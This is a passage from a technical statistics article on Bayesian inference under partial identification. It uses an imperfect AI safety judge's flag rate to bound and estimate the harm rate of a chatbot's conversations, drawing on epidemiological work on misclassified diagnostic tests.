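### The limiting posterior for 100,000 flags

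With a* = 0.70, b* = 0.90 and q = 0.10, the formula simplifies to two pieces:

- for θ between 0 and 0.10, the density is proportional to 0.3/(1 − θ);
- for θ between 0.10 and 0.143, it is proportional to (0.1 − 0.7θ)/[θ(1 − θ)].

The posterior density rises by only 11% as the harm rate θ goes from 0 to 0.10, and then falls to zero at 0.143. The density at a harm rate of 1% is about 92% of the density at 9%. The posterior mean is 0.061, and the central 95% interval runs from 0.003 to 0.125. Even after unlimited verdicts with a 10% flag rate, the developer would still consider anything from about 3,000 to 125,000 harmful conversations per million plausible.

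The posterior mean is close to 6.25%, the harm rate that the developer would calculate if it knew that sensitivity was 0.85 and specificity was 0.95. It is close because the ranges that remain possible, 0.70 to 1 for sensitivity and 0.90 to 1 for specificity, are centred on those values, not because the verdicts revealed them.

Even with a flat prior on θ, the posterior is not flat within the region. Only 17% of the probability lies above the flag rate, whereas a flat posterior would have 30% above it and a mean of 0.071. A harm rate above 10% requires missed harm to outnumber false flags, and fewer combinations of the permitted error rates allow this as the harm rate approaches 14.3%. At 14.3%, the only possible combination is a sensitivity of exactly 0.70 with no false flags.

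The same prior gives different regions for other flag rates.

| Flag rate | Identification region | Mean of limiting posterior | Central 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 to 0.143 | 0.061 | 0.003 to 0.125 |
| 0.20 | 0.059 to 0.286 | 0.160 | 0.074 to 0.257 |
| 0.30 | 0.176 to 0.429 | 0.293 | 0.200 to 0.397 |

At flag rates of 0.20 and 0.30, the region excludes a harm rate of zero. A judge with a specificity of at least 0.85 flags at most 15% of harmless outputs, so some of the flagged outputs must be harmful. Both regions are wider than the one at 0.10.

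With 1,000,000 verdicts, the posterior is very near its limit. As q varies across its 95% interval, from 0.0994 to 0.1006, the upper end of the region moves only from 0.142 to 0.144. Another million verdicts would narrow that range but leave the region almost as wide.

### Changing the prior instead of the data

Suppose the developer decides that the judge's specificity is at least 0.95 instead of 0.85. The data are still 100,000 flags and 900,000 unflagged conversations, but b* rises from 0.90 to 0.95. The lower end of the identification region becomes 1 − 0.90/0.95 = 0.053, and the upper end stays at 0.143. The mean of the limiting posterior rises from 0.061 to 0.092, and the central 95% interval runs from 0.060 to 0.130.

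The change between the two analyses came entirely from the prior, though a reader who saw only the second might think a million verdicts had shown that at least 5% of conversations were harmful. With a specificity of at least 0.95, the judge could have raised at most 50,000 false flags on a million conversations, so at least half of its 100,000 flags had to be correct. With the lower limit at 0.85, all 100,000 could have been false.

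Raising the prior's lower limit on specificity from 0.85 to 0.90 would leave the limiting posterior unchanged, because the flag rate had already ruled out specificities below 0.90. The developer's answer therefore depends on evidence that separates a specificity of 0.90 from one of 0.95, which verdict counts cannot provide. Raising the lower limit on sensitivity from 0.70 to 0.80, however, would reduce the upper end of the region from 0.143 to 0.125.

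### Simulating the limiting posterior

The formula above applies to uniform priors. For other independent priors on the three unknowns, simulation is easier:

1. Draw Se and Sp from their priors.
2. Calculate θ from the Rogan–Gladen formula at the observed flag rate.
3. Discard the draw if θ is below zero or above one.
4. Give each remaining draw a weight equal to the prior density of θ divided by J = Se + Sp − 1.

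The weighted draws of θ then follow the limiting posterior. With the developer's prior and a flag rate of 0.10, three draws might look like this.

| Se | Sp | θ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.028 | 1/0.72 = 1.39 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.096 | 1/0.94 = 1.06 |
| 0.90 | 0.87 | −0.039 | discarded |

On average, this procedure discards a third of the draws, namely those with a specificity between 0.85 and 0.90.

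The division by J comes from the change of variables from θ to q. For a perfect judge, with J = 1, the flag rate is within 0.001 of 0.10 over an interval of harm rates 0.002 wide. For a judge with J = 0.60, that interval is 0.0033 wide. With a flat prior on θ, the weaker judge is therefore more likely to produce a flag rate close to 0.10, so its draws get proportionally more weight. Gustafson gives the same factor when he writes the prior in terms of q, Se and Sp.

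For a finite number of verdicts, the developer can also draw q from a distribution that reflects its sampling error. With 100,000 flagged and 900,000 unflagged conversations, this is a beta distribution with parameters 100,001 and 900,001. The rest of the recipe stays the same, and the weighted draws then follow the exact posterior instead of its limit.

Pirikahu, Jones and Hazelton (2021), in *Bayesian Inference for Population Attributable Measures from Under-identified Models*, use a version of this method to study leptospirosis, a bacterial infection, among New Zealand abattoir workers. An imperfect test measured whether each worker had been exposed, and the researchers also recorded who had flu-like symptoms. Their weight is 1/J² instead of 1/J because the test's errors affect the counts for workers both with and without symptoms, and the change of variables contributes one factor of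 1/J for each group. They kept about 87% of their draws.

### Unweighted bias analysis

Epidemiologists often use a simpler procedure called *probabilistic bias analysis*. They draw the error rates from chosen distributions and correct the observed result for each draw, usually without applying the weights in step 4. Researchers usually take these distributions from external sources such as validation studies, according to *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research*.

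*The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan* illustrates the procedure. It evaluates software that reads stroke patients' head scans. The reference standard was a consensus of radiologists, and the analysis allowed for errors in that consensus. It drew the consensus's sensitivity from a distribution with mean 0.92 and its specificity from one with mean 0.98. It then corrected the table of results for each of 50,000 draws, discarded draws that implied negative counts, and reported the proportion it kept. A low proportion would suggest that the assumed error rates fit the data poorly.

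*Substantial underestimation of SARS-CoV-2 infection in the United States* calls probabilistic bias analysis semi-Bayesian because it has priors for the error rates but no formal likelihood connecting them to the data. The paper adds that the results are nearly identical to those of a fully Bayesian analysis when the data provide little information for updating the priors. *Accounting for bias due to outcome data missing not at random* reviews comparisons of the two approaches and reports that probabilistic bias analysis is a good approximation if the prior for the error rates contains only values that are plausible given the observed data. Otherwise, its intervals can be too wide or too narrow.

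In the running example, the weights hardly matter once the impossible draws are removed. The unweighted mean is 0.062, compared with 0.061 for the limiting posterior. The difference is larger if the prior allows weak judges. If the developer lowered the minimum sensitivity from 0.70 to 0.20, the mean would be 0.137 for the limiting posterior but 0.111 for the unweighted draws. Draws with low sensitivity imply high harm rates and also have a small J, so they count for too little without the weights.

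Unweighted draws also leave out any prior information about the harm rate. Suppose the developer expected about 5% of conversations to be harmful and expressed this as a Beta(1, 19) prior. With the original limits of 0.70 and 0.85, the limiting posterior mean would fall from 0.061 to 0.040. The unweighted analysis would still give 0.062, because the prior for θ enters only through the weights.

### Why samplers struggle on the ridge

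Most Bayesian software uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which moves step by step through the possible settings and visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. If the steps are small, successive draws are similar, so many draws carry little more information than one. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would be as informative.

For a single judge, the surface of equal likelihood forms a ridge, and a million verdicts make that ridge very thin. In the running example, if a sampler changes the specificity by 0.001 and leaves θ and Se alone, the flag rate changes by 0.0009, or three standard errors. The sampler will therefore reject most steps of that size or larger. Steps of about 0.0003 are acceptable, but a random walk then needs on the order of 100,000 moves to take the specificity from 0.90 to 1. *Posterior-based proposals for speeding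 up Markov chain Monte Carlo* (Pooley, Bishop and colleagues, 2019) describes the same difficulty for any posterior that lies in a narrow diagonal band. Moves in one unknown at a time soon leave the band, so the chain makes little progress.

More data make the problem worse. Pirikahu and colleagues measured this by multiplying the counts from their 380 workers by 10 and by 100. The table gives the effective sample size per 1,000 iterations for the share of workers exposed, which corresponds to the harm rate.

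| Method | 380 workers | 3,800 workers | 38,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling (the weighted draws above) | 849 | 852 | 851 |
| Gibbs sampling | 50.4 | 5.1 | 0.6 |
| Random-walk Metropolis | 36.4 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Metropolis with steps shaped to the ridge | 23.3 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 128 | could not tune | could not tune |

Gibbs sampling redraws one unknown, or one group of unknowns, at a time from its distribution given the rest. Random-walk Metropolis proposes small random changes and accepts or rejects them. Both lost about 98% of their efficiency as the data grew a hundredfold. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses the slope of the posterior to make longer moves. It did better on the original data, but the researchers could not make it work on the larger samples. The weighted draws were unaffected because each one starts afresh from the prior for the error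 rates, and the formula then solves for the remaining unknowns. This places each draw on the ridge without having to move along it.

A developer who fits this model with standard software should therefore check the effective sample size before interpreting the result. A chain that has explored only part of the ridge can give a credible interval much narrower than the true posterior's, and more verdicts make this more likely.

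### Models without a transparent reparameterization

Some non-identified models have no transparent reparameterization, or none that anyone can find and invert. Gustafson's 2009 paper discusses two imperfect tests applied to three populations, where the tests may tend to err on the same people. The equivalent for a developer would be two AI judges that label conversations from three sources and may be misled by the same ones.

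This model has nine unknowns: three harm rates, two sensitivities, two specificities and two measures of how far the judges' errors coincide. The data also supply nine independent probabilities, three from each source. Gustafson cites a 2005 proof by Hanson and Johnson that the model is nevertheless not identified. Since the data's distribution has as many dimensions as there are unknowns, no separate part is left over to do what Se and Sp do for a single judge.

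*Issues of parameterization and computation for posterior inference in partially identified models* proposes working with a reparameterization that is close to transparent but not exactly so. Gustafson's approach is to simulate the limiting posterior directly. His algorithm needs only a way to solve for some of the unknowns when the others and the data's distribution are given:

1. Draw some of the unknowns from their prior, solve for the rest and discard impossible results. In the two-test model, the algorithm draws two of the three prevalences and solves for everything else.
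2. Weight each draw by the prior density of the solved-for unknowns.
3. If some equations remain unsatisfied, give more weight to draws that come close to satisfying them.

The two-test model does not need step 3, but Gustafson needs it for a model of an exposure and a disease with an unobserved confounder, where seven unknowns produce only six observable probabilities. In that model, the draws almost never satisfy the remaining equation exactly, so the algorithm accepts draws that come close and gives the closest ones the most weight. A stricter tolerance makes the approximation more accurate but leaves fewer useful draws.

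The May 2009 version of the paper omits the change-of-variables factor from the weights in step 2. This factor measures how much the solved-for unknowns shift when the data's probabilities change slightly. For a single judge, the algorithm would draw Se and Sp, solve for θ and weight by the prior density of θ, without dividing by J. With a flat prior on θ, this gives the unweighted bias analysis and contradicts the density in Gustafson's own 2011 paper. The error would be negligible for the developer's original prior, but it would reduce the mean from 0.137 to 0.111 for the prior that allows sensitivities as low as 0.20.

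## How the posterior and its intervals behave as verdicts accumulate

With a finite number of verdicts, the developer is uncertain about both the flag rate and the judge's error rates. More verdicts reduce the uncertainty about the flag rate, but most of the uncertainty about the harm rate comes from the error rates.

### Splitting the posterior variance

The law of total variance, a standard identity in probability, separates the two sources of uncertainty:

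Var(θ | y) = E[Var(θ | q) | y] + Var[E(θ | q) | y]

Var(θ | q) is the variance θ would still have if the developer knew the flag rate q exactly. It depends only on the prior, because the verdicts give information about θ only through q. Its average over the flag rates that remain plausible is the *prior part* of the posterior variance. E(θ | q), or m(q) for short, is the mean harm rate at a given flag rate. The variance of m(q) across those plausible flag rates is the *sampling part*.

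As n grows, the posterior for q concentrates on 0.10. The prior part then approaches the variance of the limiting posterior, which is above zero. The sampling part shrinks like 1/n, because m(q) is close to a straight line over a short range of flag rates:

sampling part ≈ m′(q)² · q(1 − q)/n

Here m′(q) is the slope of m(q), or how much the mean harm rate changes for each unit change in the flag rate.

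For the developer's prior (a flat prior on θ, sensitivity anywhere from 0.70 to 1 and specificity anywhere from 0.85 to 1), integrating the limiting density gives a formula that holds for flag rates up to 0.15:

m(q) = A/(A + 0.357q), where A = −0.3·ln(1 − q) + (0.7 − q)·ln[(1 − q/0.7)/(1 − q)]

At q = 0.10, A is 0.00233, the mean harm rate is 0.061 and the slope is 0.63. The limiting posterior has a variance of 0.00126, or a standard deviation of 0.035. The following table gives the two parts, in millionths, when the judge flags 10% of outputs.

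| Verdicts | Prior part | Sampling part | Sampling part as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,720 | 540 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 1,320 | 36 | 2.7% |
| 10,000 | 1,260 | 3.6 | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,260 | 0.036 | 0.003% |

The prior part falls slightly at first. After 100 verdicts, flag rates well above 0.10 are still plausible, and those rates allow a wider range of harm rates. By 10,000 verdicts, the prior part has almost reached its floor of 1,259 millionths, and the sampling part is so small that removing it would not noticeably change the posterior.

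### The posterior at four sample sizes

The appendix to Gustafson's 2011 report on credible intervals gives an exact formula for the posterior at any sample size. The probability that the harm rate is below some value t is

P(θ < t | y) = E{[G((1 − t)(1 − Sp) + t·Se) − G(1 − Sp)]/J} / E{[G(Se) − G(1 − Sp)]/J}

G is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution with parameters y + 1 and n − y + 1, and the expectations are averages over the prior for Se and Sp. For a judge with given error rates, the harm rate is below t exactly when the flag rate lies between 1 − Sp and (1 − t)(1 − Sp) + t·Se. The difference between the two G values in the numerator measures how well the verdicts support flag rates in that range. The denominator measures the same support over all flag rates the judge could produce. Dividing by J applies the change-of-variables factor from the simulation recipe.

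The ends of a 95% credible interval are the values of t at which this probability is 2.5% and 97.5%. The table shows the results for the developer's prior and, for comparison, the interval for the flag rate from a flat prior on q.

| Verdicts | Flags | Posterior mean of θ | 95% interval for θ | 95% interval for q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.073 | 0.004 to 0.178 | 0.06 to 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.063 | 0.003 to 0.131 | 0.083 to 0.120 |
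| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.003 to 0.126 | 0.094 to 0.106 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.061 | 0.003 to 0.125 | 0.0994 to 0.1006 |

Between 1,000 and 1,000,000 verdicts, the interval for q becomes about 32 times narrower, as we would expect from a thousandfold increase in data. The width of the interval for θ falls only from 0.128 to 0.122. If the developer only wants to know the harm rate, it gains almost nothing by paying for more than the first few thousand verdicts.

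### The posterior mean converges, but not to the truth

The posterior mean settles down quickly as verdicts accumulate, which could make it look more trustworthy than it is. Gustafson's 2005 paper on identifiability explains why it does so. The posterior mean of θ equals the posterior mean of m(q), and m(q) depends only on the flag rate, which is identified. Standard large-sample theory therefore applies. The posterior mean approaches m(q) with a standard error of about

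m′(q) · √[q(1 − q)/n]

This shrinks with the square root of the sample size, as the standard error of an ordinary estimate does. In the running example, it is 0.63 × 0.0003 = 0.00019 after a million verdicts, half the standard error of the Rogan–Gladen estimate for a judge with known error rates of 0.85 and 0.95.

However, m(q) is the average harm rate under the prior at that flag rate, and the true harm rate will generally be different. Gustafson combines the two sources of error in an approximate root-mean-square error, the typical distance between the posterior mean and the truth:

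√{[m(q) − θ]² + m′(q)² · q(1 − q)/n}

If the judge is perfect, the true harm rate is 0.10. The posterior mean approaches 0.061, and its error only falls from about 0.0390 after 1,000 verdicts to 0.0386 after 1,000,000. If the judge's true sensitivity is 0.85 and its true specificity is 0.95, the developer sees the same verdicts, but the harm rate is 0.0625 and the posterior mean ends up within about 0.001 of it.

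Repeating the exercise wouldn't expose the error. If the developer drew a second million conversations and ran the same judge and analysis, the two posterior means would probably differ by less than 0.001. The agreement would show only that the judge had flagged both samples at nearly the same rate.

### Coverage for one true harm rate

The coverage of an interval procedure is how often its intervals contain the true value over repeated samples. In an identified problem, a 95% credible interval normally has coverage close to 95% when the sample is large. As data accumulate, the interval's width and the variation in its position from sample to sample shrink at the same rate, so about one interval in twenty still misses the true value.

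The developer's interval for θ behaves differently because its position settles while its width barely changes. With enough verdicts, nearly every sample gives almost the same interval, from 0.003 to 0.125. As Gustafson points out, coverage (the share of samples whose interval contains the true harm rate) therefore tends to 100% if the true rate is inside this range and to 0% if it is outside.

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.70 and never raises a false flag. The true harm rate is then 0.143, which the developer's prior just allows. In this case, more verdicts make the developer more likely to report an interval that excludes the true rate. After 100 verdicts with 10 flags, the interval extends to 0.178 and contains the true rate. After 1,000 verdicts with 100 flags, it extends only to 0.131 and excludes it. By 10,000 verdicts, the judge would have to flag far more outputs than usual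 for the interval to reach 0.143.

Gustafson's 2005 paper shows how extreme this can be by simulating a related problem in which 2,000 people each take two imperfect tests. The model is non-identified because the test results have only three independent probabilities, but there are five unknowns (prevalence and each test's sensitivity and specificity). He simulated 200 datasets for each of two sets of true values and calculated 80% credible intervals for prevalence. For the sensitivities and specificities, he used either a Beta(18, 4) prior, with a mean of 0.82, or a Beta(10, 1) prior, with a mean of 0.91.

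| True prevalence | Prior for the error rates | Bias of posterior mean | Coverage of 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Beta(18, 4) | −0.012 | 100% |
| 0.30 | Beta(10, 1) | −0.032 | 100% |
| 0.15 | Beta(18, 4) | 0.074 | 4% |
| 0.15 | Beta(10, 1) | 0.050 | 91% |

In the third row, one test has a true specificity of 0.65, far below the prior mean of 0.82. The posterior therefore underestimates how many positive results are false alarms, and so overestimates how many are due to the condition.

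An identifiable model did not guarantee good coverage either. Gustafson also analysed the data with the identifiable model that splits people into two subpopulations. With flat priors, its 80% intervals covered the truth 93% of the time for the first set of true values but 23% of the time for the second. The two prevalences differed by just 0.07, and 2,000 people were too few for large-sample theory to apply. More data would eventually bring this model's coverage to 80%, but would not do so for the non-identified model.

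### Coverage averaged over the prior

The 95% level is exact when averaged over the harm rates and error rates in the developer's prior. Suppose we draw a harm rate, a sensitivity and a specificity from that prior, simulate verdicts from them and calculate the 95% credible interval. If we repeat this many times with new draws, 95% of the intervals will contain the harm rate that produced their verdicts.

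Among simulated cases with the same number of flags, the harm rates follow the posterior for that number. The credible interval holds 95% of the posterior by construction, so it contains the harm rate in 95% of those cases. This is true for every possible number of flags, so it is true overall. This proof does not depend on the sample size or on identifiability, and Gustafson stresses that the result is exact for any n.

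As verdicts accumulate, the interval's coverage at each possible truth tends to 0% or 100%, while its average coverage over the prior stays at 95%. The truths where coverage tends to 0% must therefore have a total prior probability of 5%. Gustafson calls these truths the "bad" subset of the parameter space.

If 1,000 developers had chatbots and judges drawn at random from the prior, and each collected a very large number of verdicts, about 950 of their 95% intervals would contain the true harm rate and about 50 would miss it. If they all then collected new verdicts from the same chatbots and judges, the intervals that missed would belong to almost exactly the same 50 developers. In an identified problem, about 50 intervals would also miss each time, but they would mostly belong to different developers.

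This guarantee depends on the prior matching the distribution that generates the true values. Gustafson (2005) tested this by drawing new true error rates for each of 200 simulated datasets. When the analyst's prior for the error rates matched the one that generated them, the 80% intervals covered the truth 77% and 82% of the time, which is consistent with 80% given the number of simulations. When the true error rates came from the Beta(10, 1) prior but the analyst used Beta(18, 4), coverage fell to 62%. The opposite mismatch raised coverage to 90% and made the intervals 50% longer on average.

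How the developer should interpret the 95% depends on whether judges like its own really have sensitivities spread evenly between 0.70 and 1 and specificities spread evenly between 0.85 and 1. If it chose those limits only because they seemed reasonable, the 95% describes its beliefs, and there is no reason to expect 95% of such intervals to contain the true harm rate.

### Failures are equally probable at every flag rate

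Gustafson proves that, if the prior is right, a flag rate that was very surprising under that prior does not make the developer's interval any more likely to be wrong in the limit. For any identified quantity, such as the flag rate, and any value of it that the prior allows, the limiting 95% interval fails with a probability of exactly 5%.

The proof applies the averaging result to a narrower prior. Suppose we restrict the developer's prior to settings with a flag rate of 0.10. Averaged over this new prior, its 95% interval still fails 5% of the time. With unlimited data, the verdicts determine that the flag rate is 0.10 under either prior, so both priors lead to the same limiting interval. The original prior's interval must therefore also fail for 5% of the settings with that flag rate. The same argument works for every other flag rate.

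Under the developer's prior, for instance, flag rates near 2% are about a fifth as likely as flag rates near 10%, but the limiting interval is equally likely to be wrong after either. A surprising flag rate can still be a useful check, because it may be evidence that the prior is wrong, in which case the theorem no longer applies.

The probability that the developer's limiting interval misses the true harm rate is constant, but the combinations of sensitivity and specificity that cause a miss change with the flag rate. If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.72 and a specificity of 0.98, a flag rate of 0.10 means the true harm rate is 0.114, which is inside the limiting interval of 0.003 to 0.125. With the same judge and prior, a flag rate of 0.30 means the true harm rate is 0.400, which is just above the interval's upper end of 0.397.

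The developer therefore cannot use a fixed list of unusual error rates to decide when to distrust its interval. In Gustafson's simulations with the same prior, the interval can fail when either sensitivity or specificity is high and the other is low, but no single boundary in terms of the two rates separates failures from successes. When he fixes the flag rate, a smooth boundary separates them.

An unusual harm rate isn't a reliable sign that the interval will miss it, either. A harm rate of 0.13 is outside the limiting interval at a flag rate of 0.10 but well inside it at 0.20, where the interval runs from 0.074 to 0.257. Gustafson finds the same pattern in a randomized trial in which some participants do not take their assigned treatment. Many of the settings where the interval missed the true effect had treatment effects near the middle of the prior.

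### An experiment with five true settings

To see how quickly coverage approaches its limit, Gustafson simulated measuring a trait with a single imperfect test. His prior was flat, except that sensitivity had to be at least 0.70 and specificity at least 0.90. He chose five sets of true parameter values, all with a true flag rate of 0.25, each closer than the last to the corner of the prior where sensitivity is lowest and specificity highest. For each set and sample size, he simulated 4,000 datasets and recorded how often a 90% credible interval contained the true prevalence.

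The following table adds the true prevalence, from the Rogan–Gladen formula, and the share of the limiting posterior that lies above it.

| Se | Sp | True prevalence | Limiting posterior above the truth | Coverage tends to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.286 | 22% | 100% |
| 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.300 | 14% | 100% |
| 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.314 | 7.7% | 100% |
| 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.329 | 3.4% | 0% |
| 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.343 | 0.8% | 0% |

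A central 90% interval leaves out the top 5% of the posterior. In the limit, it runs from about 0.192 to 0.322, so it contains the first three true prevalences and misses the last two. Elsewhere, the 2011 report pairs 90% intervals with an error probability of 0.05, which would correspond to 95% intervals. But the experiment's results fit only the 90% level, because a 95% interval would leave out only the top 2.5% and so would contain the fourth true prevalence.

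The third and fourth settings differ by one percentage point in sensitivity and one in specificity. The verdicts look the same in both, but with enough data the interval almost always contains the true harm rate in one setting and almost always misses it in the other.

In Gustafson's simulations, which used sample sizes from about 20 to 20,000, coverage approached zero slowly in the last two settings. For the fourth setting, a normal approximation puts coverage at roughly 40% after 2,000 observations and still close to 10% after 20,000. The true prevalence is only 0.006 above the end of the limiting interval, so ordinary variation in the flag rate often shifts the interval enough to include it. A simulation at a moderate sample size could therefore mislead a developer into thinking its intervals were only somewhat unreliable.

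### Credible intervals and confidence sets

A frequentist confidence set must meet a stricter standard by containing the true value at least 95% of the time for every truth the assumptions allow, even one that a prior makes improbable. This usually makes little difference in identified problems, because credible and confidence intervals agree in large samples. *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Moon and Schorfheide, 2012) shows that the two kinds of interval still differ in large samples when the problem is only partially identified.

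They compare both kinds of set with the estimated identification region. Their Bayesian sets are highest-posterior-density sets, which include the most probable values, up to the stated share of the posterior. In large samples, these sets leave out part of the estimated region, while frequentist confidence sets extend beyond its ends.

In the running example with a million verdicts, the estimated region runs from 0 to 0.143. The developer's 95% highest-density set runs only from 0 to about 0.118, because it leaves out the top of the region, where the posterior density is lowest. A simple confidence set, formed by combining the regions for every flag rate in the 95% confidence interval for q, runs from 0 to 0.144. It extends slightly beyond the estimated region because the flag rate is still slightly uncertain. With more verdicts, the upper end of the confidence set would move down towards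 0.143, but the upper end of the highest-density set would stay near 0.118.

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes credible sets of this kind as too narrow from the frequentist perspective. Harm rates between 0.118 and 0.143 are consistent with the verdicts and with the developer's limits on the error rates, and the credible set excludes them only because the prior gives them little weight. If the true rate is in that range, the credible set will almost certainly exclude it, and collecting more verdicts will not help.

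Bayesians reply that a credible set describes where the harm rate probably lies, given the verdicts and the prior, whereas a confidence set comes from a procedure that works even for the least favourable truth. A harm rate of 0.143 requires the judge to have both the lowest permitted sensitivity and perfect specificity. Someone who believes the developer's prior would think this combination very unlikely and would see no reason to lengthen the interval to allow for it. Gustafson notes that frequentist methods that guarantee coverage in the worst case have to use longer intervals, which then contain the true value more often than necessary in other cases.

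Bayesians disagree about how much weight to give the shape of the posterior within the region. Liao and Jiang (2010), in *Bayesian analysis in moment inequality models*, see it as an advantage because their simulations suggest that, with a proper choice of prior, the posterior provides more information about the true value than the region alone. Gustafson has also argued for this advantage, though he describes Moon and Schorfheide as more cautious. His *Bayesian inference in partially identified models* (2014) uses decision theory to examine how much a distribution over the region helps.

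Liao and Jiang's finding depends on a proper choice of prior, and this condition matters most for the developer. The developer has good reason to consider harm rates above 0.118 unlikely if the limits and distributions in its prior come from careful tests of many similar judges. If it picked a flat distribution for convenience, it has no such reason, and a reader who does not share its prior can reasonably ignore the difference between 0.118 and 0.143.

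A developer can also use Bayesian methods without claiming where θ lies within the region. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) distinguishes credible sets for the unknown quantity from credible sets for the identification region, and constructs the second kind without a prior on the unknown quantity. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* describes several methods of this type whose sets are also valid by frequentist standards. These methods place a prior only on what the data identify, which here is q, and translate its posterior into a posterior for the region. In the running example, this gives harm rates from 0 to 0.144, the same as the confidence set. The developer still has to assume lower limits on sensitivity and specificity, but not how likely each value above those limits is.

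## What a posterior that never concentrates can still say

The posterior for the harm rate stays wide however many verdicts the developer collects, but it still supports four kinds of statement. The strongest rules out some harm rates altogether. Two others put limits on the judge's error rates and compare two chatbots. Probabilities for harm rates inside the identification region are the weakest because they depend on the whole prior.

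### Harm rates the verdicts exclude

If the judge's sensitivity is at least 0.70 and its specificity at least 0.85, a flag rate of 0.10 implies a harm rate between 0 and 14.3%. The developer can therefore conclude that at most about 143,000 of its million conversations are harmful, or 144,000 after allowing for sampling error.

The upper limit requires only the assumption about sensitivity, not the limit on specificity or a probability distribution for the error rates.

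More verdicts strengthen the evidence against harm rates outside the identification region. *Bayesian analysis in moment inequality models* proves, for a broad class of partially identified models, that the posterior density at any fixed distance outside that region falls exponentially fast as data accumulate. In the running example, a harm rate of 15% requires a flag rate of at least 0.105. If 1,000 of 10,000 verdicts are flags, the data are about four times as probable at a flag rate of 0.10 as at 0.105. If 10,000 of 100,000 are flags, they are about 700,000 times as probable. A harm rate of 14% is inside the region, so no number of verdicts will exclude it.

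Such exclusions can settle real disputes. Stoye (2021), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, studied data from the first months of COVID-19, when some commentators speculated that the disease was no deadlier than flu. He assumed that the swab test had a sensitivity between 0.70 and 0.95 and never gave a false positive, and that infected people were at least as likely to be tested as the uninfected. These assumptions put an upper limit on the number of infections, and so a lower limit on deaths per infection. By mid-April 2020, the lower limit for Italy was well above the fatality rate of flu.

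An exclusion is only as reliable as the assumption behind it, and some assumptions about a test amount to assumptions about prevalence. Stoye criticizes an earlier analysis by Manski and Molinari for assuming that between 60% and 90% of negative results were correct. This assumption means that at least 10% of negative results are wrong, so some people must be infected even if every test is negative. It also allows up to 40% to be wrong, so no data can bring the upper limit on prevalence below 40%.

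When 10% of tests are positive, that assumption puts prevalence among the people tested between 19% and 46%. It also implies a sensitivity between 0.22 and 0.53, which Stoye considers far too low to be plausible. A developer that made the same assumption about its unflagged conversations, and also assumed no false flags, would get the same figures from a flag rate of 0.10. The developer should therefore set its limits on sensitivity and specificity, and check what any other assumption implies about them.

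### What the flag rate shows about the judge

A better-than-chance judge has a specificity of at least 1 − q, so the flag rate of q = 0.10 raises the lower limit on specificity from the prior's 0.85 to 0.90. The developer initially assumed that the judge flags at most 15% of harmless conversations and now knows that it flags at most 10%.

The flag rate does not narrow the range of sensitivity in a comparable way, because it implies only that sensitivity is at least 0.10, and the prior already sets a minimum of 0.70.

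Under the developer's prior, the verdict counts also raise the mean specificity from 0.925 to 0.949 and lower the mean sensitivity slightly, from 0.85 to 0.84. These changes depend on how the prior distributes probability, but the new lower limit of 0.90 on specificity holds for every prior that makes the judge better than chance.

The developer can also put an upper bound on the number of harmful conversations the judge did not flag. If the judge's sensitivity is at least 0.70, it missed at most 42,857 harmful conversations, so at least 95.2% of the 900,000 unflagged conversations are harmless. For a test with no false positives, Stoye gives the share of negative results that are correct as (1 − q/Se)/(1 − q). This share rises with sensitivity, so the lowest permitted sensitivity gives the lowest share. His paper incorrectly states that the share falls as sensitivity rises.

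There is no similar result for the flagged conversations, since all of the flags could be false.

### Comparing two chatbots with one judge

Suppose the developer releases an update meant to make its chatbot safer. It runs the same judge on a million conversations with the new version, and the flag rate falls from 0.10 to 0.08. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both versions, subtracting one flag-rate equation from the other gives

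q_old − q_new = J · (θ_old − θ_new)

The false positive rate cancels out when we subtract one flag rate from another. San Martín and González (2010), in *Bayesian identifiability*, use the same flag-rate equation as an example and note that apparent prevalence (here, the flag rate) rises with true prevalence (the harm rate) when sensitivity plus specificity exceeds 1. Under that condition, a fall in the flag rate means that the harm rate fell too, even though neither harm rate is known.

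J is at most one, so the harm rate must have fallen by at least as much as the flag rate, which fell by two percentage points. The standard error of the difference in flag rates is about 0.04 percentage points, so sampling error hardly matters.

The developer's assumptions also put an upper limit on how much the harm rate fell. The new flag rate of 0.08 means the judge's specificity is at least 0.92. Its sensitivity is at least 0.70, so J is at least 0.62 and the harm rate fell by at most 0.02/0.62, or 3.2 percentage points. The update therefore removed between 20,000 and 32,000 harmful conversations per million. This range is far narrower than the one for either harm rate alone.

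The developer can say that the harm rate fell by at least 20% in relative terms, but not by how much more. If the judge never raises a false flag, the harm rate fell by exactly 20%. If its specificity is 0.95, the harm rate fell by 40%, because 5 points of both flag rates are false flags. If its specificity is 0.92, all of the new version's flags are false, so the update eliminated harm.

All of this depends on the judge having the same error rates on both versions. Suppose the old version has a harm rate of 6.25%, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.85 and its specificity 0.95, which gives a flag rate of 0.10. The update makes the chatbot's harmless replies blander, so the judge wrongly flags fewer of them and its specificity rises to 0.975, while its sensitivity stays the same. A flag rate of 0.08 then corresponds to a harm rate of (0.08 − 0.025)/(0.85 − 0.025), or about 6.7%, so harm has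 increased even though flags fell by a fifth.

The general equation shows why such a small change matters so much:

q_new − q_old = J_old · (θ_new − θ_old) + θ_new · (change in Se) + (1 − θ_new) · (change in false positive rate)

When most conversations are harmless, a change in the false positive rate changes the flag rate by almost the same amount. The developer can therefore conclude that a two-point fall in flags means less harm only if it is confident that the false positive rate fell by less than about two points. A fall in sensitivity could mislead the developer in the same way. If sensitivity on the new version were 0.45 and specificity were still 0.95, the new harm rate would be 7.5%.

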